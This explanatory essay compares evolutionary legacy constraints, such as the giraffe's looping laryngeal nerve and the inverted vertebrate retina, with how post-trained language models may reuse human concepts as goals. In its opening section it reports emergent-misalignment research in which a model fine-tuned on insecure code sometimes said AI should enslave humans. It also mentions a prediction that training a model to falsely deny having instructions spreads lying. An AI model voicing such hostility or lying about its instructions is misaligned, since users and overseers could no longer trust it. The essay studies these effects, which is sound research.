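# How goals built from human-derived concepts carry the marks of their origin

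## What does it mean for a goal to inherit constraints from older concepts?

Evolution usually makes a new organ by modifying an old one, and the result often keeps features that only the older role explains. In the giraffe, one of the nerves that control the voice box runs from the brain down the neck to the chest and back up. Fitch (2012), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution*, attributes this route to constraints on how the embryo develops, not to anything natural selection favoured as the neck grew longer.

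Some AI researchers suspect that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire goals in a comparable way. Their best-known evidence comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), which trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. When asked about subjects unrelated to code, it also sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, which nobody had trained it to say. One explanation is that in human writing, people who slip flaws into other people's software tend to wish others harm, and that the model learned the ill will along with the insecure coding.

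That explanation combines several claims that could each be true or false independently. Separating them requires a few terms from machine learning and evolutionary biology.

### Characters inside a text predictor

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict, piece by piece, a very large body of mostly human-written text, such as books, news, code and forum threads. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but is not yet much of an assistant. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant, using either examples of good answers or rewards for them. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, and it is narrow when the data cover a single kind of task, as the insecure code did.

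Predicting text takes more than knowing grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants. He writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to track what Linda doesn't know and what David wants. A persona, in the essay's sense, is a character like Linda or David, with traits, beliefs and aims, that a model can represent and speak as. The assistant persona is the character a post-trained model speaks as when it answers users.

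In the early days this character was a figure in a document. Researchers gave a base model fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant, added a user's question, and let the model continue the text. Marks and colleagues think that post-training refines the same character without much changing the underlying mechanism. They are unsure how complete this account is, and they take seriously the possibility that the network has aims of its own that belong to no character. A goal here therefore means whatever inside a model makes it steer towards some outcomes and away from others across situations. This definition leaves open whether the goal belongs to the persona or the network beneath it, and whether the model is conscious.

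Pretraining also shapes how a model predicts that characters will behave. A human association is a link between traits, ideas or events that is common in human writing, such as the link between cheating and malice. The pretraining prior is the behaviour that a model predicts for a character in a given situation from its pretraining text alone. If the people who cheat in that text are mostly spiteful, a base model continuing a story about a cheat will tend to give the character some spite.

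### Concepts as directions

Researchers can test any of this only if they can find concepts inside the network. At each stage of processing, a network holds a long list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with very many dimensions. Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to a direction in that space. A common way to find such a direction is to run the model on texts that show the concept and on texts that don't, then subtract the average list of numbers for the second group from the average for the first.

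If *h* is the list of numbers and *f* is a direction of length one, the product *h·f* measures how strongly the concept is present. Replacing *h* with *h* + *αf* strengthens the concept by *α*, and replacing it with *h* − (*h·f*)*f* removes it. If the model's behaviour changes accordingly, the direction helps cause that behaviour. Some concepts need a small set of directions, a subspace, instead of one.

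*From Weights to Activations* (2026) lists concepts for which researchers report such directions, including sentiment, the language of a text, truthfulness and political ideology. It is less clear how far the pattern extends. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak hypothesis, that networks encode some features approximately as directions, from a strong one, that they encode all or nearly all features this way. The claim about goals requires only the weak hypothesis, provided it holds for the concepts that matter, like deceit or helpfulness.

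The directions that represent two concepts in a network can overlap. If the directions for cheating and malice have a dot product of 0.3, a push of 10 along "cheating" also raises the reading for "malice" by 3. Overlap is one way a network could physically link concepts, but a later stage of the network might also compute malice from cheating even where the two directions don't overlap. Overlap also doesn't prove that two concepts are associated. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), networks pack many features into overlapping subspaces, and a direction that researchers recover from a limited set of texts may be contaminated by whatever else varied in those texts.

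### Gould and Vrba's taxonomy

The biological vocabulary goes back to *Exaptation*, by the palaeontologists Gould and Vrba (1982). They complained that biologists used the word "adaptation" both for a feature that natural selection built for the job it now does and for any feature that is useful now, whatever its origin. Darwin had already seen the problem. The open seams in a newborn mammal's skull help it through the birth canal and may even be indispensable. But young birds and reptiles, which only have to get out of an egg, have the same seams, so selection did not make the seams for birth.

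Gould and Vrba used "adaptation" only for a feature that selection shaped for its current use, and they called what such a feature does its "function". They used "exaptation" for a feature that is useful now but that selection did not shape for this use, and they called what it does an "effect". Exaptations arise by co-option, in which an existing structure takes on a new role. The structure may have been an adaptation for something else, or it may have had no use before.

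A co-opted structure will probably not suit its new role perfectly, so Gould and Vrba expected selection to keep modifying it through what are called secondary adaptations. The arrangement of the limb bones in land vertebrates is an exaptation for walking, since it predates life on land, while many details of bone shape and muscle are secondary adaptations to walking. This cycle of co-option and modification can repeat. Gould and Vrba illustrated it with a borrowed scenario, which they did not vouch for, in which feathers evolved for warmth, then helped small running dinosaurs catch insects, and then served in flight. The black heron of Africa now also uses its wings as a sunshade, spreading them over shallow water so that it can see the fish.

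Quanta Magazine's *Evolution as Opportunist* reported in 2013 that some biologists consider the distinction empty because every structure derives from an earlier one. "Nothing was ever designed for what it is currently used for," said Greger Larson of Durham University. Joe Thornton, a molecular evolutionary biologist, replied that what matters is whether selection produced the feature for the role in question, regardless of its ancestry. Past selection is hard to reconstruct, but Andreas Wagner and Aditya Barve avoided that problem by using simulations. They generated 500 random metabolic networks, requiring only that each could live on glucose, and found that 96% could also live on other foods, almost five others on average. Because they had selected only for the ability to live on glucose, they knew that the other abilities were by-products.

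Language models are more like the simulation than the feather, because a developer can save the base model and compare it with the post-trained model. In this analogy, predicting text is the old role and guiding an assistant's conduct is the new one. If pretraining formed a concept of honesty to predict what honest people write, that concept would be an exaptation once it shaped the assistant's answers. Any changes post-training then made to suit the concept to the assistant's work would be secondary adaptation. The analogy is inexact in at least one way. Gould and Vrba held that exaptations arise at random with respect to their later effects, whereas developers choose pretraining because they expect to use what it produces.

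### The claim in four premises

A legacy constraint is a limit or tendency that a structure has because of what it was built from, not because of what it now does. As Fitch points out, the length of a giraffe's neck is an adaptation to browsing on high leaves, but the number of bones in it is not. Giraffes have seven neck vertebrae, like nearly all other mammals, including whales with hardly any neck. The same organ can therefore be an adaptation in some respects and a legacy in others. The word "constraint" sounds more negative than it should. The philosopher Brigandt, in *From Developmental Constraint to Evolvability*, shows that biologists of the 1980s already used it for whatever makes some forms easier to reach as well as for whatever rules others out.

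Applied to language models, the claim that goals have legacy constraints comes down to four premises:

1. Post-training starts from a network that is already full of human concepts.

2. When post-training gives a model goals, it reuses those concepts instead of building new ones.

3. The reused concepts keep the links to one another that they had in human writing.

4. Goals therefore spread to new situations along those links.

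Each of these can fail even when the ones before it hold. Researchers can check whether a base model contains human concepts by looking for them, but it is harder to establish that post-training reuses those concepts. Marks and colleagues expect reuse because they think training, like evolution, tends to adapt a useful structure when one is available. They compare personas to the vertebrate forelimb skeleton, which evolved into arms, wings and flippers. They also report that some features appear only after post-training, and they warn that the evidence may be biased, because the available tools will mostly find reuse if reused concepts are easier to interpret than new ones.

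Even if a model's goals reuse human-derived concepts, post-training might cut the links between those concepts. It might keep a concept of cheating, for example, but detach it from malice. This secondary adaptation would erase the inherited association. Researchers can test for it by strengthening one concept before and after post-training and checking whether the concepts originally linked to it still become stronger too. Behaviour can also spread for reasons unrelated to meaning. Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when a question's format resembled the training data. To support the last premise, the pattern of spread must match human associations better than it matches similarities of that kind. The main testing ground is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad harmful behaviour, but the premises are not specific to harm.

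The links between concepts may help designers as well as hinder them. For example, a developer can train a model to keep its instructions confidential either by saying that it doesn't know of any or by saying that it can't reveal them. Marks and colleagues predict that training on the first answer, which is untrue, will make the assistant more likely to lie elsewhere, because a character who tells one convenient lie probably tells others. If they are right, the same association would help keep a consistently truthful assistant truthful in situations its training didn't cover.

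### Impossible, unlikely and costly

People who call a structure constrained may mean that it could not be different, that it is unlikely to be different, or that it could be different only with some disadvantage. Biologists have had to learn to distinguish these meanings.

*Two Concepts of Constraint* (Amundson, 1994) discusses a thought experiment that the developmental biologist Pere Alberch proposed in 1982. When the forms of many animals are plotted by two measurements, they fall into clusters with empty space between them. In the experiment, the members of one cluster breed for many generations with as little selection and as much mutation as possible. If their descendants fill the gaps, selection had kept the gaps empty. If most of the gaps remain, development cannot produce the missing forms, however useful they might have been.

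Braendle, Baer and Félix (2010), in *Bias and Evolution of the Mutationally Accessible Phenotypic Space*, studied nematode worms whose ancestors had accumulated mutations for about 250 generations with minimal selection. They recorded errors in the development of the egg-laying organ and found that some were common and others rare or absent. They reserve "developmental constraint" in the strict sense for forms that mutation cannot produce at all, and use "bias" for the milder case where some forms are just more probable. Counting alone does not always distinguish the two. A defect in which the organ lacked precursor cells never appeared among some 2,600 mutated worms of the standard laboratory strain, but it appeared in about two per thousand worms of a strain of a related species. *The logic of monsters* notes that identifying bias also requires knowing what variation would look like without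 the biasing factor. For language models, the natural comparison is with a network that learned from different text.

Whether a form harms the organism is a separate question from whether the form can arise. According to Fitch, human embryos with an unusual number of neck vertebrae are fairly common, but biologists find them only among miscarriages and dead infants, so the variation occurs but is usually fatal. A form can also be rigid and do little or no harm. Plants can place their leaves around the stem only in certain spiral patterns, some of which shade the lower leaves more than others. In computer simulations that Amundson describes, longer gaps between the leaves or a different tilt made up for the lost light. He concludes that a constraint on form need not limit how well the organism does.

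Purposeful behaviour does not require human concepts. Marks and colleagues point out that networks with no pretraining have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from reward alone. They argue only that training which starts from a pretrained model will probably reuse the human concepts the model has already learned. Whether a developer can separate two linked traits, for instance by training a model to cheat in one kind of game and nowhere else, depends on how much extra data and computing this takes and how much of the model's ability elsewhere is lost.

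## Why does the recurrent laryngeal nerve take so long a route?

The recurrent laryngeal nerve, which takes the detour in the giraffe, works nearly all the muscles of the larynx, or voice box. There is one on each side of the neck. Its fibres leave the brainstem inside the vagus, a large nerve that continues to the chest and abdomen, and pass close to the larynx on the way down. They leave the vagus in the upper chest, loop under a large artery and climb back up the neck. In humans, according to *Neurological Complications in Thyroid Surgery*, the climb is about 12 cm on the left, where the nerve loops under the aorta. On the right it is 5–6 cm, because the nerve loops under the subclavian artery, the main supply of the arm.

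The loop is longer in animals with longer necks. Wedel (2012), in *A Monument of Inefficiency*, put the nerve's path at nearly 5 m in a giraffe with a 2.4 m neck, and at 28 m or more in the dinosaur *Supersaurus*, whose neck was about 14 m long. No nerve survives in the fossils, but Wedel reasoned that extinct species very probably had the loop too, because all living four-limbed vertebrates have it and the nerve appears in the embryo before a neck separates the throat from the heart.

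### From gill arch to larynx

Early vertebrate embryos have a row of bulges on each side of the throat, the pharyngeal arches, each with an artery running through it. The first jawed vertebrates had seven, as Graham, Hikspoors and colleagues (2023) explain in *A revised terminology for the pharyngeal arches and the arch arteries*. One formed the jaw, one formed the hyoid (in humans, the bone at the root of the tongue) and five carried gills. Human embryos have only five arches. Anatomists call the last one the sixth, partly because they used to think a fifth appeared briefly and vanished. Graham and colleagues found no such arch in reconstructions of human and mouse embryos, and propose naming the last arch "pulmonary", after its artery. Most writers on the laryngeal nerve still call it the sixth.

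In a fish, the heart lies close behind the head. *Left Right Patterning, Evolution and Cardiac Development* traces the arch arteries of all vertebrate embryos to a marine ancestor in which they carried blood from the heart through the gills. A nerve that ran from the vagus to the last arch, passing behind that arch's artery, followed a short route.

The human embryo has a similar layout for a few days. By about 34 days after fertilisation, the last pair of arch arteries has formed, there is hardly any neck, and the heart sits just below the throat. The nerve to the future larynx takes a short path beneath the last of these arteries, on the side away from the head. Then the neck lengthens and the heart descends into the chest with its arteries. The nerve joins the vagus at one end and enters the larynx at the other, with an artery across its middle, so the descending artery drags the nerve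 down with it, as *Neurological Complications in Thyroid Surgery* describes, and leaves it in a loop.

The left and right nerves take different routes because the arteries they loop under develop differently. *Increased prediction of right nonrecurrent laryngeal nerve in thyroid surgery* explains that the left nerve stays hooked under the artery of the sixth arch. Before birth this artery is the ductus arteriosus, which lets blood bypass the lungs, and afterwards it shrinks to a ligament beside the aorta. On the right, the corresponding stretch of artery disappears, so the nerve moves up to the artery of the fourth arch, which becomes the start of the subclavian artery.

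### New work for old muscles

In the textbook account, the muscles that work the larynx evolved from gill-arch muscles, and each kept the nerve of its arch. According to *Developmental, Physiological and Phylogenetic Perspectives on the Expression and Regulation of Myosin*, one laryngeal muscle comes from the fourth arch, and its nerve, the superior laryngeal, leaves the vagus high in the neck and takes a direct path. All the other laryngeal muscles come from the sixth arch and depend on the recurrent nerve.

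Poopalasundaram, Richardson and colleagues (2019) dispute this in *Diminution of pharyngeal segmentation and the evolution of the amniotes*. They stained chick and mouse embryos for genes active where muscle and cartilage form, and found no such activity in the rear arches while those arches existed. The muscles and cartilages of the larynx appear only after the arches have merged, and two of the main cartilages come from a different embryonic tissue than the fish gill skeleton does. Poopalasundaram and colleagues call the textbook match between arches and larynx "but supposition" and regard the larynx as a new structure.

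The laryngeal muscles may nonetheless be old. Heude, Dutel and colleagues (2024), in *Co-option of neck muscles supported the vertebrate water-to-land transition*, scanned one specimen each of several fishes, salamanders and a lizard. They found laryngeal muscles in a bichir, a coelacanth and a lungfish, all of which have lungs, though the coelacanth's are vestigial. They propose that the muscles first helped to ventilate the lungs, and that land vertebrates kept this use and also came to use the muscles to make sound. On this account, the muscles are an exaptation for voice. Researchers are less certain how these muscles develop in fish embryos than in mouse embryos.

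The dispute over the muscles makes little difference to the explanation of the nerve's route. On either account, selection acted on what the muscles could do, and the nerve came with them, already on the far side of an artery. Nobody has proposed that the loop itself acquired a new function. It was harmless in an animal without a neck, and it lengthened as the neck did. The route is a legacy constraint, inherited along with useful muscles.

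The French biologist François Jacob called this way of building tinkering. In *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977) he contrasted the engineer, who works from a plan with the right materials, with the tinkerer, who makes do with whatever is lying around. One of his examples was the lung, which began as a piece of the gullet. An engineer designing a giraffe could run a new nerve straight to the larynx, while a tinkerer who already had a working nerve would let it stretch. Zimmer (2010), a blog post on the giraffe by the science writer Carl Zimmer, describes much the same history, in which the nerve was laid out in neckless fish and then modified little by little.

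### Delay and damage

A signal takes time to travel the extra distance, and measurements in horses allow a rough estimate of how much. *Asymmetric recurrent laryngeal nerve conduction velocities and dorsal cricoarytenoid muscle electromyographic characteristics* reports average speeds on the left side of 66.8 m per second where the fibres run inside the vagus and 41.4 m per second in the far part of the nerve. If a giraffe's nerve conducts at the same speeds and each leg of the journey is 2.5 m, the delay is

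*t* = 2.5/66.8 + 2.5/41.4 ≈ 0.037 + 0.060 ≈ 0.10 seconds.

A signal would take about 0.005 seconds to travel along a direct branch of perhaps 30 cm. In *Supersaurus*, where the nerve ran 14 m down the neck and 14 m back up, a signal at the same speeds would take more than half a second. The brain can allow for a constant delay by sending a command early, as it might in a planned swallow, but not when something unexpected enters the airway.

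Faster fibres would shorten the delay. According to a table in *Critical Review of Transcutaneous Vagus Nerve Stimulation*, thick fibres with a heavy coat of myelin, a fatty insulation, carry signals at 80–120 m per second, while thin fibres with little myelin carry them at 3–30 m per second. Giraffes reportedly have thicker and more heavily myelinated fibres in this nerve. At 100 m per second, their signals would cover 5 m in 0.05 seconds, half the time estimated above. If selection thickened the fibres because this shortened the delay, the thickening is a secondary adaptation that left the route unchanged.

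Horses show no such compensation. In the same measurements, the far part of the left nerve conducted more slowly than that of the shorter right nerve, which averaged 53.5 m per second. These horses were clinically normal, but the slowing may be an early sign of recurrent laryngeal neuropathy, a disease common in tall breeds. In this disease, the far ends of the nerve fibres degenerate and the muscle that opens the airway wastes away. Affected horses tire early and make a noise called roaring when they gallop. *A genome-wide association study for recurrent laryngeal neuropathy in the Thoroughbred horse* gives a prevalence of 15–19% in Thoroughbreds and notes that several studies link the risk to height.

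The nerve's length is a plausible cause of the disease. Its motor fibres are the longest in the horse, at up to 2.5 m, according to *Recognising the potential of large animals for modelling neuromuscular junction physiology*, and the damage is mainly on the left, where the nerve is longer. But the exact cause is still unknown, and inherited differences account for perhaps a third to nearly half of the variation in risk. Breeders have also selected Thoroughbreds for racing, so we can't infer from the disease how much the loop harms a wild animal.

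Heart operations on children show the harm of the long route more clearly than thyroid surgery does. The left nerve is at risk in these operations because it lies against the ductus arteriosus, as *Iatrogenic pediatric unilateral vocal cord paralysis after cardiac surgery* explains, and it would not be in the chest at all if it ran directly to the larynx. In thyroid surgery, damage to the nerve can leave a patient hoarse or, if both sides are damaged, struggling to breathe, but a direct nerve would also have to cross this region. Some people do have a direct nerve, and surgeons who don't recognise it injure it more often, in 13–14% of cases against 2–4% for the usual kind, according to figures that Lanzagorta Ortega, Hernández Martínez and colleagues (2026) cite in *Intraoperative identification of a left non-recurrent laryngeal nerve by neuromonitoring*. Surgeons don't expect to find it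 there, and it has no slack to absorb a pull.

### Why a shorter route has not evolved

Direct nerves, which anatomists call non-recurrent, show that the body can manage without the loop. In *The Non-Recurrent Laryngeal Nerve*, Henry, Sanna and colleagues (2017) pooled 53 studies and estimated that 0.7% of people have a non-recurrent nerve on the right. Among cadavers the figure was 1.4%, perhaps because dissectors see more of the neck than surgeons do. On the left they found two among 20,006 nerves, or 0.01%, both in people whose organs were arranged in mirror image. Other estimates for the left range from 0.004% to 0.04%, but in *Left Nonrecurrent Laryngeal Nerve*, Ahumada, Hojaij and colleagues (2022) could list only seven reported cases, including their own.

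Henry and colleagues describe the variant as asymptomatic, but the way it arises makes it harder for selection to favour, even in animals with long necks. In nearly nine out of ten right-sided cases, the right subclavian artery is abnormal too. The fourth arch artery, which should have formed its first part, has disappeared, so nothing holds the nerve down when the heart descends. Blood instead reaches the right arm through a vessel that branches off further along the aorta and usually passes behind the gullet. Many people never notice this, but it can cause trouble swallowing, a chronic cough or poor circulation in the arm.

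The change would have to be larger on the left, where the aorta and the ductus arteriosus are in the way. Apart from the two mirror-image patients, everyone on Ahumada and colleagues' list had an aorta that arched to the right. A direct nerve is therefore possible, but the known way to get one is to rebuild the great vessels around the heart. In a human, a direct nerve on the right would save roughly 12 cm, or about two thousandths of a second. A giraffe would gain more, but only if the change in its arteries did no harm. A direct nerve on the right would also leave the longer left one unchanged.

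A mutation might in principle guide the growing fibres in front of the artery instead of behind it, without any change in the artery itself. The obvious candidates are the roughly one in ten right-sided cases in which nobody found an abnormal artery. Henry and colleagues report doubts about these cases, because no one confirmed that the supposed nerve came from the vagus. It may have been a connecting branch from another nerve. Selection also could not move the nerve across the artery through a series of small mutations, as it could thicken the fibres, because a nerve passes either in front of an artery or behind it, with no stage in between.

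The arteries are hard to change because so much else depends on them. The philosopher William Wimsatt and the psychologist Jeffrey Schank call this generative entrenchment. In *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability* (Wimsatt and Schank, 2004), they picture an organism as a network in which arrows run from each part or event to whatever it affects. A part's entrenchment is how much lies downstream of it. In their simplest models, the chance that a change is an improvement falls exponentially with the number of parts downstream. Suppose a change has a 90% chance of leaving any one dependent part unharmed, independently of the rest. With 10 dependent parts, the chance that all are unharmed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With 50, it is about 0.5%.

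Wimsatt and Schank tested the idea on simulated networks of genes that the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman had designed. Kauffman gave every connection the same importance. After 1,000 generations of mutation and selection, random connections had replaced about 45% of the good ones, and he concluded that selection could not preserve a large network in detail. Wimsatt and Schank made the loss of a connection reduce fitness more when more parts lay downstream of it. The networks lost about as many connections as before, but almost all the lost connections had few parts downstream.

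The Austrian zoologist Rupert Riedl had earlier described much the same thing as "burden", the number of features that depend on a given one. He proposed a formula, *F* ≈ *B*^(2/3) × 10⁶, in which *B* is a feature's burden and *F* is how long the feature stays fixed in evolution. A feature with a thousand times the burden would last a hundred times as long. Schmitt (2026) reproduces the graph behind this formula in *Form and Law* but does not vouch for its content. The formula's precision seems optimistic.

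The arch arteries form early and go on to supply the head, arms and lungs, which makes them hard to change. Far fewer structures depend on the nerve, and its route has stayed the same mainly because it lies behind those arteries.

Entrenched features can still change, however. The aorta arches to the right in birds and to the left in mammals, while reptiles have an arch on each side. Wimsatt and Schank list amphibians, sea squirts and sea urchins as groups in which early development has changed more than their models predict, and they expect duplicated or self-contained parts to vary more freely. The reason early organ formation is so conservative is also uncertain, and *Evolvability of body plans* (Galis, 2023) gives two explanations. One is entrenchment, in which mutations at this stage have many side effects and selection removes them. The other, proposed at least for insects, is that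 the stage is so robust that mutations seldom alter it. Whether trained neural networks have anything comparable is a separate question.

### Do the side branches justify the route?

The recurrent laryngeal nerve sends branches to the windpipe and gullet on its way up, but these don't explain why the fibres bound for the larynx go down to the chest first. Some writers cite the branches to argue that the loop is no detour. The branches may well be useful, but the vagus already runs down the neck beside both organs and could supply them from there. Fibres bound for the larynx don't need to go to the chest just because a branch to the lower windpipe does. Some of the branches to the gullet, which are mainly sensory, leave the nerve close to the larynx, where a direct nerve would arrive anyway.

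If the windpipe and gullet depended on the loop, people with direct nerves should have trouble with them. Lanzagorta Ortega and colleagues describe a 57-year-old woman with a direct left nerve who had no hoarseness or difficulty swallowing before her operation. When others with the variant do have trouble swallowing, the misplaced artery pressing on the gullet is enough to explain it. This evidence is limited because the surveys counted nerves and did not measure sensation in the windpipe.

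The arrangement of the arteries is also a fairly good predictor of where the exceptions occur, while the usefulness of the route is not. Ahumada and colleagues describe a surgical team that studied a patient's unusual vessels before a thyroid operation in 2018 and correctly predicted a direct nerve on the left. But another team operated on four patients with the relevant anomalies and found a direct left nerve in only one. A right-sided aorta is not enough to produce a direct left nerve if some of the ductus arteriosus remains. In a patient described in 1935, the left nerve still looped under a fibrous remnant of the ductus.

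## Is the inverted retina a defect or only a sign of its history?

The loop in the laryngeal nerve has no known benefit, so it is easy to regard as a flaw. The retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye, is harder to judge. In vertebrates, the photoreceptors, which detect light, lie at the back of this sheet and point away from the lens, so light has to cross several layers of other cells to reach them. Biologists call such a retina inverted, and they still disagree about whether it works worse than one facing the other way.

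Most of the cells in front of the photoreceptors are nerve cells. *Shedding light on dark adaptation* describes their connections. Rods, which work in dim light, and cones, which work in bright light and distinguish colours, send signals to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells. Horizontal and amacrine cells modify the signals on the way. The long fibres of the ganglion cells form the optic nerve. Because the ganglion cells are nearest the lens, their fibres have to pass through the retina to reach the brain. They all pass through at one point, which has no photoreceptors, so each eye has a blind spot there. People rarely notice it because the other eye covers the gap, and the brain fills it in when the other eye is closed.

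An octopus eye also has a single chamber and a round lens, but no blind spot. Hanke and Kelber (2020), in *The Eye of the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)*, describe a retina made mainly of photoreceptors, with their light-sensitive ends facing the lens and their nuclei further back. Each photoreceptor has its own nerve fibre, and the fibres leave through the back of the eye in bundles of about 20. Since an octopus has 20–30 million photoreceptors, there must be a million or more bundles. They run to the optic lobes of the brain, which do the processing that vertebrates begin inside the eye.

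### An outgrowth of the brain

The vertebrate retina faces backwards because of how it develops from the brain. Early on, a flat sheet of cells along the embryo's back rolls up into a tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. The outer surface of the sheet becomes the lining of the tube. A hollow bulge then grows from each side of the tube's front end towards the skin, and the far wall of the bulge folds inwards to make a double-walled cup. The inner wall becomes the retina, and the outer wall becomes the pigment epithelium, a layer of dark cells behind the retina.

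The light-sensitive part of a photoreceptor grows from one end of the cell, the apical end (Lamb, 2009, *Evolution of vertebrate retinal photoreception*). In the flat sheet, the apical ends of the cells face the outside world. Once the sheet has rolled up, they face the hollow of the tube, and in the cup they face the pigment epithelium, away from the light. The eyes of squid and insects develop instead from skin on the sides of the head, according to the biologist Dan-Eric Nilsson, quoted in *Scientists say the hidden “third eye” inside your skull* (Dolan, 2026). When a patch of skin sinks in to form a cup, its outer surface still faces the light.

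A mutation could turn the vertebrate photoreceptors around only by reversing the cells end to end or changing how the brain folds. Either change would probably disrupt many other things, so the orientation looks like a legacy constraint.

In *A possible origin of the inverted vertebrate retina revealed by physical modeling*, Oomens (2024) objects that accounts based on the embryo, including Lamb's, don't explain how the orientation evolved. Oomens proposes that a light-sensitive patch bulged outwards until it became a transparent ball on a stalk. The photoreceptors on its surface faced outwards, but light that entered at the front also crossed the ball and struck the photoreceptors at the rear from behind. An opaque layer later grew over the rear, so the photoreceptors there received light only from the front of the ball and formed an inverted retina. In Oomens's calculations, about 73% of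 the photoreceptors are in the rear half of the ball. This suggests that such an eye could have worked, but not that any ancestor of the vertebrates had one.

### What the layers in front cost

*Müller cells are living optical fibers in the vertebrate retina* (Franze, Grosche and colleagues, 2007) cites an older comparison of these layers to "a thin diffusing screen" over the film in a camera. In earlier measurements, the retina scattered 1–5% of the incoming light back towards the lens. Franze and colleagues estimate that the total scattering, including light that continues forwards at the wrong angle, is at least twice that. The eye therefore loses little light, but stray light can blur the image or reduce its contrast.

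In mice, much of the damage to the image comes from the photoreceptors themselves. Subramanian, Weigert and colleagues projected striped patterns through freshly removed retinas (*Rod nuclear architecture determines contrast transmission of the retina and behavioral sensitivity*, 2019). Retinas from mutant mice without photoreceptors transmitted 49% more detail than complete ones. The light-sensitive ends of photoreceptors carry images well, so the researchers attribute the loss to the thick layer of rod nuclei in front of those ends. In an octopus, the nuclei are behind the light-sensitive ends, where they can't degrade the image.

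The human eye provides some evidence that the front layers do harm. They are missing from the fovea, the small pit in the retina that gives people and other higher primates their sharpest vision. According to *A Comparative Analysis of the Camera-like Eyes of Jumping Spiders and Humans*, the fovea has only five of the retina's ten layers, and its only cells are photoreceptors, pigment cells and supporting cells. The nerve cells that serve it lie to the side, which would be hard to explain if they made no difference to the image.

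The biologist Nathan Lents gives a different argument that the inverted retina is a defect. In the blog post *Is Nocturnal Eye Shine an Adaptation for the Backwards Retina?*, Lents argues that the tapetum, the mirror behind the retina that makes a cat's eyes shine at night, compensates for an inferior layout by giving photoreceptors a second chance to catch light they missed. Lents reports that vertebrates have evolved such mirrors dozens of times, while octopuses and their relatives never have, although many of them live in equally dark water. Jumping spiders have both kinds of retina. Their main eyes have photoreceptors that face the light and never have a tapetum, while their secondary eyes have inverted retinas and often have one.

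The spiders are better evidence than octopuses and squid, which probably inherited their retina from a common ancestor and so count as little more than one case. An octopus retina may also lack a mirror because light reflected from behind it would have to cross the cell bodies and nerve fibres before reaching the photoreceptors. A mirror might therefore be less useful there even if the photoreceptors missed just as much light. Lents suggests grafting a tapetum onto a cephalopod retina to test whether it detects more light.

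### What the layout offers

The nerve cells of the retina take up space, and the eye needs a gap between the lens and the photoreceptors anyway so that light can come to a focus. *Space-saving advantage of an inverted retina* (2009) argues that the inverted layout is actually the better one for saving space, especially in small eyes. A rough calculation shows why size matters. If an eye is a ball of radius *r*, and its nerve layers have thickness *t*, moving them behind the photoreceptors without altering the optics would multiply the volume of the eye by

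((*r* + *t*)/*r*)³.

If the nerve layers are 0.15 mm thick, a human eye, 24 mm across, would grow in volume by about 4%, while an eye 1 mm across would more than double.

The first vertebrates were small, so the layout may have helped them a good deal. The 2009 paper concludes that the layout probably made image-forming eyes easier to evolve, and that small species which depend on sight still benefit. Humans have kept it, although it saves them very little space at their size. A structure that was a good solution for an ancestor can therefore be a legacy in a descendant.

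Processing the image inside the eye has the advantage of reducing the number of fibres that have to leave it. A human eye has more than 100 million photoreceptors but only about a million fibres in its optic nerve, whereas an octopus sends a fibre from every photoreceptor. This advantage doesn't depend on having the nerve cells in front of the photoreceptors, however. The same cells could in principle process the image just as well from behind, if the eye had room for them there.

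Lamb's explanation depends on the chemistry of vision. The pigment in a photoreceptor holds a bent molecule called retinal. When light strikes the molecule, it straightens and sets off the cell's signal. The pigment then needs a bent molecule before it can respond to light again. In the rhabdomeric photoreceptors typical of invertebrate eyes, a second photon can restore the bent form. Vertebrate pigments lost this ability, probably as a side effect of a change that made them better at triggering the signal. Vertebrate photoreceptors instead pass the used molecule, as vitamin A, to the pigment epithelium, which can restore the bent form in the dark.

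This is a reason for the photoreceptors to lie against the pigment epithelium, which has to be behind them because a dark layer in front would block the light. Lamb thinks that the need for recycling led to the inside-out retina, though he warns that much of this history is speculative. Oomens cites Albalat, who concluded that the ancestor of vertebrates did not yet have the recycling machinery. If that is right, the orientation may have come first, and its usefulness for recycling would be an exaptation. But Lamb points out that the larvae of sea squirts, which are close relatives of vertebrates, have a pigment cell beside their photoreceptors that probably restores retinal. The pigment epithelium also isn't the only source of recycled retinal, since Müller cells inside the retina help to resupply the cones.

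### Light guides and rearranged nuclei

Müller cells also give light a path through the layers in front of the photoreceptors. These long, funnel-shaped supporting cells run from the retina's inner surface to the photoreceptors. When Franze and colleagues shone light through guinea pig retinas, they saw a regular pattern of bright spots. Using dyes, they identified the cells that scattered the least light as Müller cells.

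An optical fibre keeps light inside because it bends light more strongly than the material around it. Müller cells have the same property, with a refractive index of 1.380 along the stalk against 1.358 for the neighbouring nerve cells. Whether a fibre this thin can guide light depends on a quantity that engineers call *V*:

*V* = (π*d*/*λ*)√(*n*₁² − *n*₂²),

where *d* is the width of the fibre, *λ* is the wavelength of the light, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the refractive indices inside and outside. Franze and colleagues calculated values of 2.6–2.9 for red light and 3.6–4.0 for blue-green light, enough to carry a few patterns of light with little loss. *V* stays nearly constant along the cell, although its width and refractive index change.

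They then tested single cells by holding each one between the ends of two optical fibres and sending light through it. When they removed the cell, less light reached the second fibre. When they put the fibres slightly out of line, a cell between them increased the light that got through by up to nine times.

The experiments show that Müller cells can guide light, but not how much this improves an animal's vision. Müller cells also keep nerve cells alive and working, which may be why they first came to span the retina. In that case, their light guiding may have begun as an exaptation. They contain few mitochondria, which scatter light, and this would fit some later selection for transparency. Light guiding also can't explain the sharpest human vision. According to the website vision-research.eu, the image could be no finer than the spacing of the Müller cells, and the cones in the fovea are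 packed more closely than that.

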